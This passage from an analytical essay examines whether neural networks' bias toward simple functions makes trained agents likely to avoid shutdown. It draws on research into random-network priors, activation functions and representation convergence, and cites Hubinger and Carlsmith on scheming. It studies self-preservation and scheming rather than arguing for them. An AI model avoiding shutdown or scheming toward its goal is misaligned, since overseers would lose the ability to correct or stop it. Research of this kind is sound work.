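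With one common way of drawing the network's parameters, each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit, so the network was about equally likely to produce a function at each level of complexity. This is close to what a simplicity prior requires.

Mingard and colleagues then changed how widely the random weights were spread, using networks in which each unit applies tanh, an S-shaped function, to the sum of its inputs. With weights spread eight times as widely, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so much more numerous that the network mostly produced those. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, these networks also did much worse on the other 64 than networks with less widely spread weights when the target function was simple. A 2023 version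 of the work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, reports a similar pattern for pictures of digits and everyday objects.

The steepness of the penalty is therefore partly an engineering choice. In the example with a thousand terminal states, each extra bit halved the weight, so a program for being off that was ten bits shorter than the others cancelled the 999-to-1 advantage of carrying on. If each extra bit divided the weight by the square root of 2 instead, the ten bits would change the odds by a factor of only 32, and carrying on would still be favoured by about 31 to 1.

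In the theory behind these results, a function's probability is at most about 2^-K times a constant. Carlsmith suspects that this theorem is close to empty, because for any distribution we can assign short codes to whatever is probable. He finds the experiments more substantial, because they use a practical measure of simplicity, such as Lempel-Ziv, that doesn't depend on what the network tends to produce.

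That measure has its own encoding, though, because someone has to choose the order in which to list the 128 outputs, and the network has one too. The network's weights all come from the same distribution, so reordering the seven input bits doesn't change which functions are probable. This covers 5,040 of the roughly 4 × 10^215 ways to relabel the 128 inputs, and nearly all of the others would change which functions are probable.

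### Random networks as reward functions

A random network is often as likely to compute a function as its negative, a property that ordinary programming languages lack. The last step in many networks is a weighted sum, and engineers usually draw its weights so that positive and negative values are equally likely. If we use such networks as reward functions, with a state as input and a reward as output, the earlier argument from changing the sign of the rewards shows that the odds in favour of carrying on are at least even.

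How far above even they are depends on how the network reads the states. Take eight terminal states, one of which is being off, and the simplest possible network, which multiplies each input by its own random weight and adds up the results. For a patient agent:

| Input format | Chance that being off has the highest reward | Odds in favour of carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| One number from 0 to 7, with off as 0 | 1/2 | even |
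| Eight inputs, one for each state | 1/8 | 7 to 1 |
| Seven inputs, one for each other state, all 0 when off | 1/128 | 127 to 1 |
| One number from 0 to 7, with off as 3 | 0 | always carries on |

In the third row, shutdown is best only if all seven weights are negative. In the last row, the reward either rises or falls with the number, so a middle state can never be best. All the formats distinguish the same eight states. A deeper network could make a middle state best, but its last weighted sum would apply to features it computes itself, so the same question arises about how those features represent being off.

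### The bias depends on the design

Different network designs favour different functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) evaluated many kinds of untrained networks on a grid of points and measured how complex their output patterns were. Networks with ReLU activations, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0, produced simple patterns at any depth and with weights of any size. Networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations produced much more complex patterns as the weights or the depth grew. Residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer, made the patterns simpler in every design, while multiplying internal signals together made them more complex.

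They also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. With random weights, its output looked like white noise, and it was practically useless for learning. This gives some hope of a common standard, since engineers will not adopt designs that can't learn. The researchers suggest that popular components became popular partly because they favour simple functions.

But the same experiments show that ordinary-looking choices can change which features a trained network relies on. Teney and colleagues trained small networks on images of handwritten digits next to a band of colour. Both the digit and the colour predicted the right answer during training, and separate tests showed which one a network relied on. In networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, this depended on a constant that multiplied the signal just before the activation. A small constant led to reliance on the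 colour, and a moderate one made the digit easier to learn. The training data favoured neither feature, much as most of the cheese mazes did not favour the cheese over the dish.

The choice of activation function also affects the complexity of larger models' outputs. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, random weights and generated sequences of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), averaging over 1,000 sequences. The standard design produced fairly repetitive sequences. Replacing its activation function with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex.

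Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an algorithm to search for the activation function that worked best on each of more than 20 datasets. For image classification, the search found something very similar to the functions already in use. When networks were given the same images of digits but had to output the digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten categories, quite different activations did clearly better, and the trained networks computed more complex functions. A reward is also a number, so results on classification may not carry over to it.

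Two designs can also favour equally complex functions without favouring the same ones. On a set of house-number photographs, networks with ordinary and learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity. The odds of power-seeking depend on which particular goals are simple to encode, and an overall complexity score doesn't identify them.

### Do different networks learn the same features?

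If separately trained networks ended up with the same features, we could take the encoding from existing agents and use it to make forecasts about the next one. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their internal representations converge on a shared one that reflects the structure of the world, even when one model is trained on images and another on text. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh and colleagues tested this by measuring whether models place similar data points close together.

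Gröger, Wen and Brbić found two flaws in such tests (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). Some measures give wider networks higher scores even when the data are unrelated noise. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers. They corrected for both flaws by shuffling which caption went with which image and counting only agreement beyond what the shuffled pairs produced.

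They applied the correction to 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of models, each with one vision model and one language model. A standard measure that compares all the similarities at once had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. A measure of shared neighbours takes the ten images nearest to each image in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model, and checks how many match. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed about which items are close together, but not about how far apart they are.

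In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues showed that the agreement extends beyond local structure. They connected all 1,024 items in each model using the shortest possible set of links and counted how many links each pair of models shared. All 204 pairs shared more links than chance would predict. They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. Under a rule in which a 10 per cent mismatch cuts a link's score by about three fifths, the models kept 35 per cent of their original agreement on links and 39 per cent on neighbours. When a 1 per cent mismatch was enough for the same cut, they kept about 6 per cent of each. A stricter rule necessarily lowers the scores, but the tendency for larger models to agree more also faded.

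The odds of carrying on rather than switching off depend heavily on the distances between states. Suppose a network places the eight terminal states at almost equal distances from one another in its feature space, with the off state very slightly farther out. Suppose also that an agent's reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights equally likely to point in any direction. The off state then has the highest reward about one time in eight, so the odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of carrying on. If the off state were much farther out in the same direction, every state would still have the same neighbours in the same order, and the shortest set of links would still join the same pairs. But the reward would depend mostly on whether the weights point towards the off state or away from it, and the odds would fall to nearly even.

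With a thousand other states, the same move would change the odds from about 1,000:1 to nearly even. Two networks could therefore match perfectly on both measures that survived the correction and still give very different odds.

Similar representations may also stand for different things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on correlations can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. For example, a feature that is active both when a robot is off and when it is idle could represent "off" or "off or idle", and only the first reading gives a goal that requires shutdown. The paper suggests that examining how a system uses a representation in a task would be a stronger test.

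Almost all this evidence concerns images, text and video. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) aims to extend the hypothesis to models that predict the results of actions, an area it describes as largely unexplored. That area includes how an agent represents its own shutdown.

### Is there a goal inside the agent to measure?

Turner's objection that a reward signal need not become the agent's goal rests on how training works. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the trainer adjusts the network to make each action the network took more likely, and the reward sets the size of the adjustment. A reward of 2 doubles the adjustment that a reward of 1 would produce, and a reward of 0 produces none. The network need never receive the reward as an input. Turner therefore compares reward to a learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the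 parameters. He thinks of training as chiselling circuits into the network, and those circuits need not represent the reward.

The length of the engineers' reward program may therefore be a poor guide to the agent's goal. The claim about simple goals could still hold, since it concerns whatever goal the agent ends up with. But a trained network may contain no such goal. It could have a collection of habits, such as heading for dishes and turning right at corridors, with no single function that ranks all the states.

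Hubinger's analysis assumes a more neatly divided agent, whose complexity is the sum of three parts: a model of the world, a procedure for planning, and a goal. Only the goal varies. Carlsmith doubts that the parts separate so cleanly, because an agent that pursues its goal by scheming may need extra parameters for that kind of reasoning. Similarly, the goal of reaching CHERRY favours avoiding shutdown only if the agent works out that it can't reach CHERRY once it is off. A short description of the goal leaves out what the agent must learn to make that connection.

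Features also change while the agent learns. The experiments on random parameters describe a network before training, and Mingard and colleagues say that their methods are unlikely to explain how learning new features improves performance. If we wait until training ends to identify the features, the goal will already have formed, and we could simply test whether the agent accepts shutdown. The features would help with a forecast only if they carried over to agents not yet trained.

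In a footnote, Carlsmith also weakens the case for expecting simple goals at all. One explanation for a network's preference for simple functions is that patterns in the world tend to be simple, so networks with this preference predict well. But there is usually no true goal for the agent to get right, so that explanation doesn't carry over easily from an agent's beliefs to its goals.

Nobody appears to have measured the simplicity-weighted odds in a learned representation, though the tools exist. Researchers could train agents of several designs in an environment where shutdown is possible but never comes up, and record how each network represents the off state and the alternatives. They could then draw many random reward functions on those features, giving more weight to those that need fewer or smaller parameters, and count how many favour avoiding shutdown. Repeating this with different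 activation functions, input formats and random seeds would show how much the odds vary. It would be harder to test whether the odds predict what the same agents do when given a real chance to shut down.
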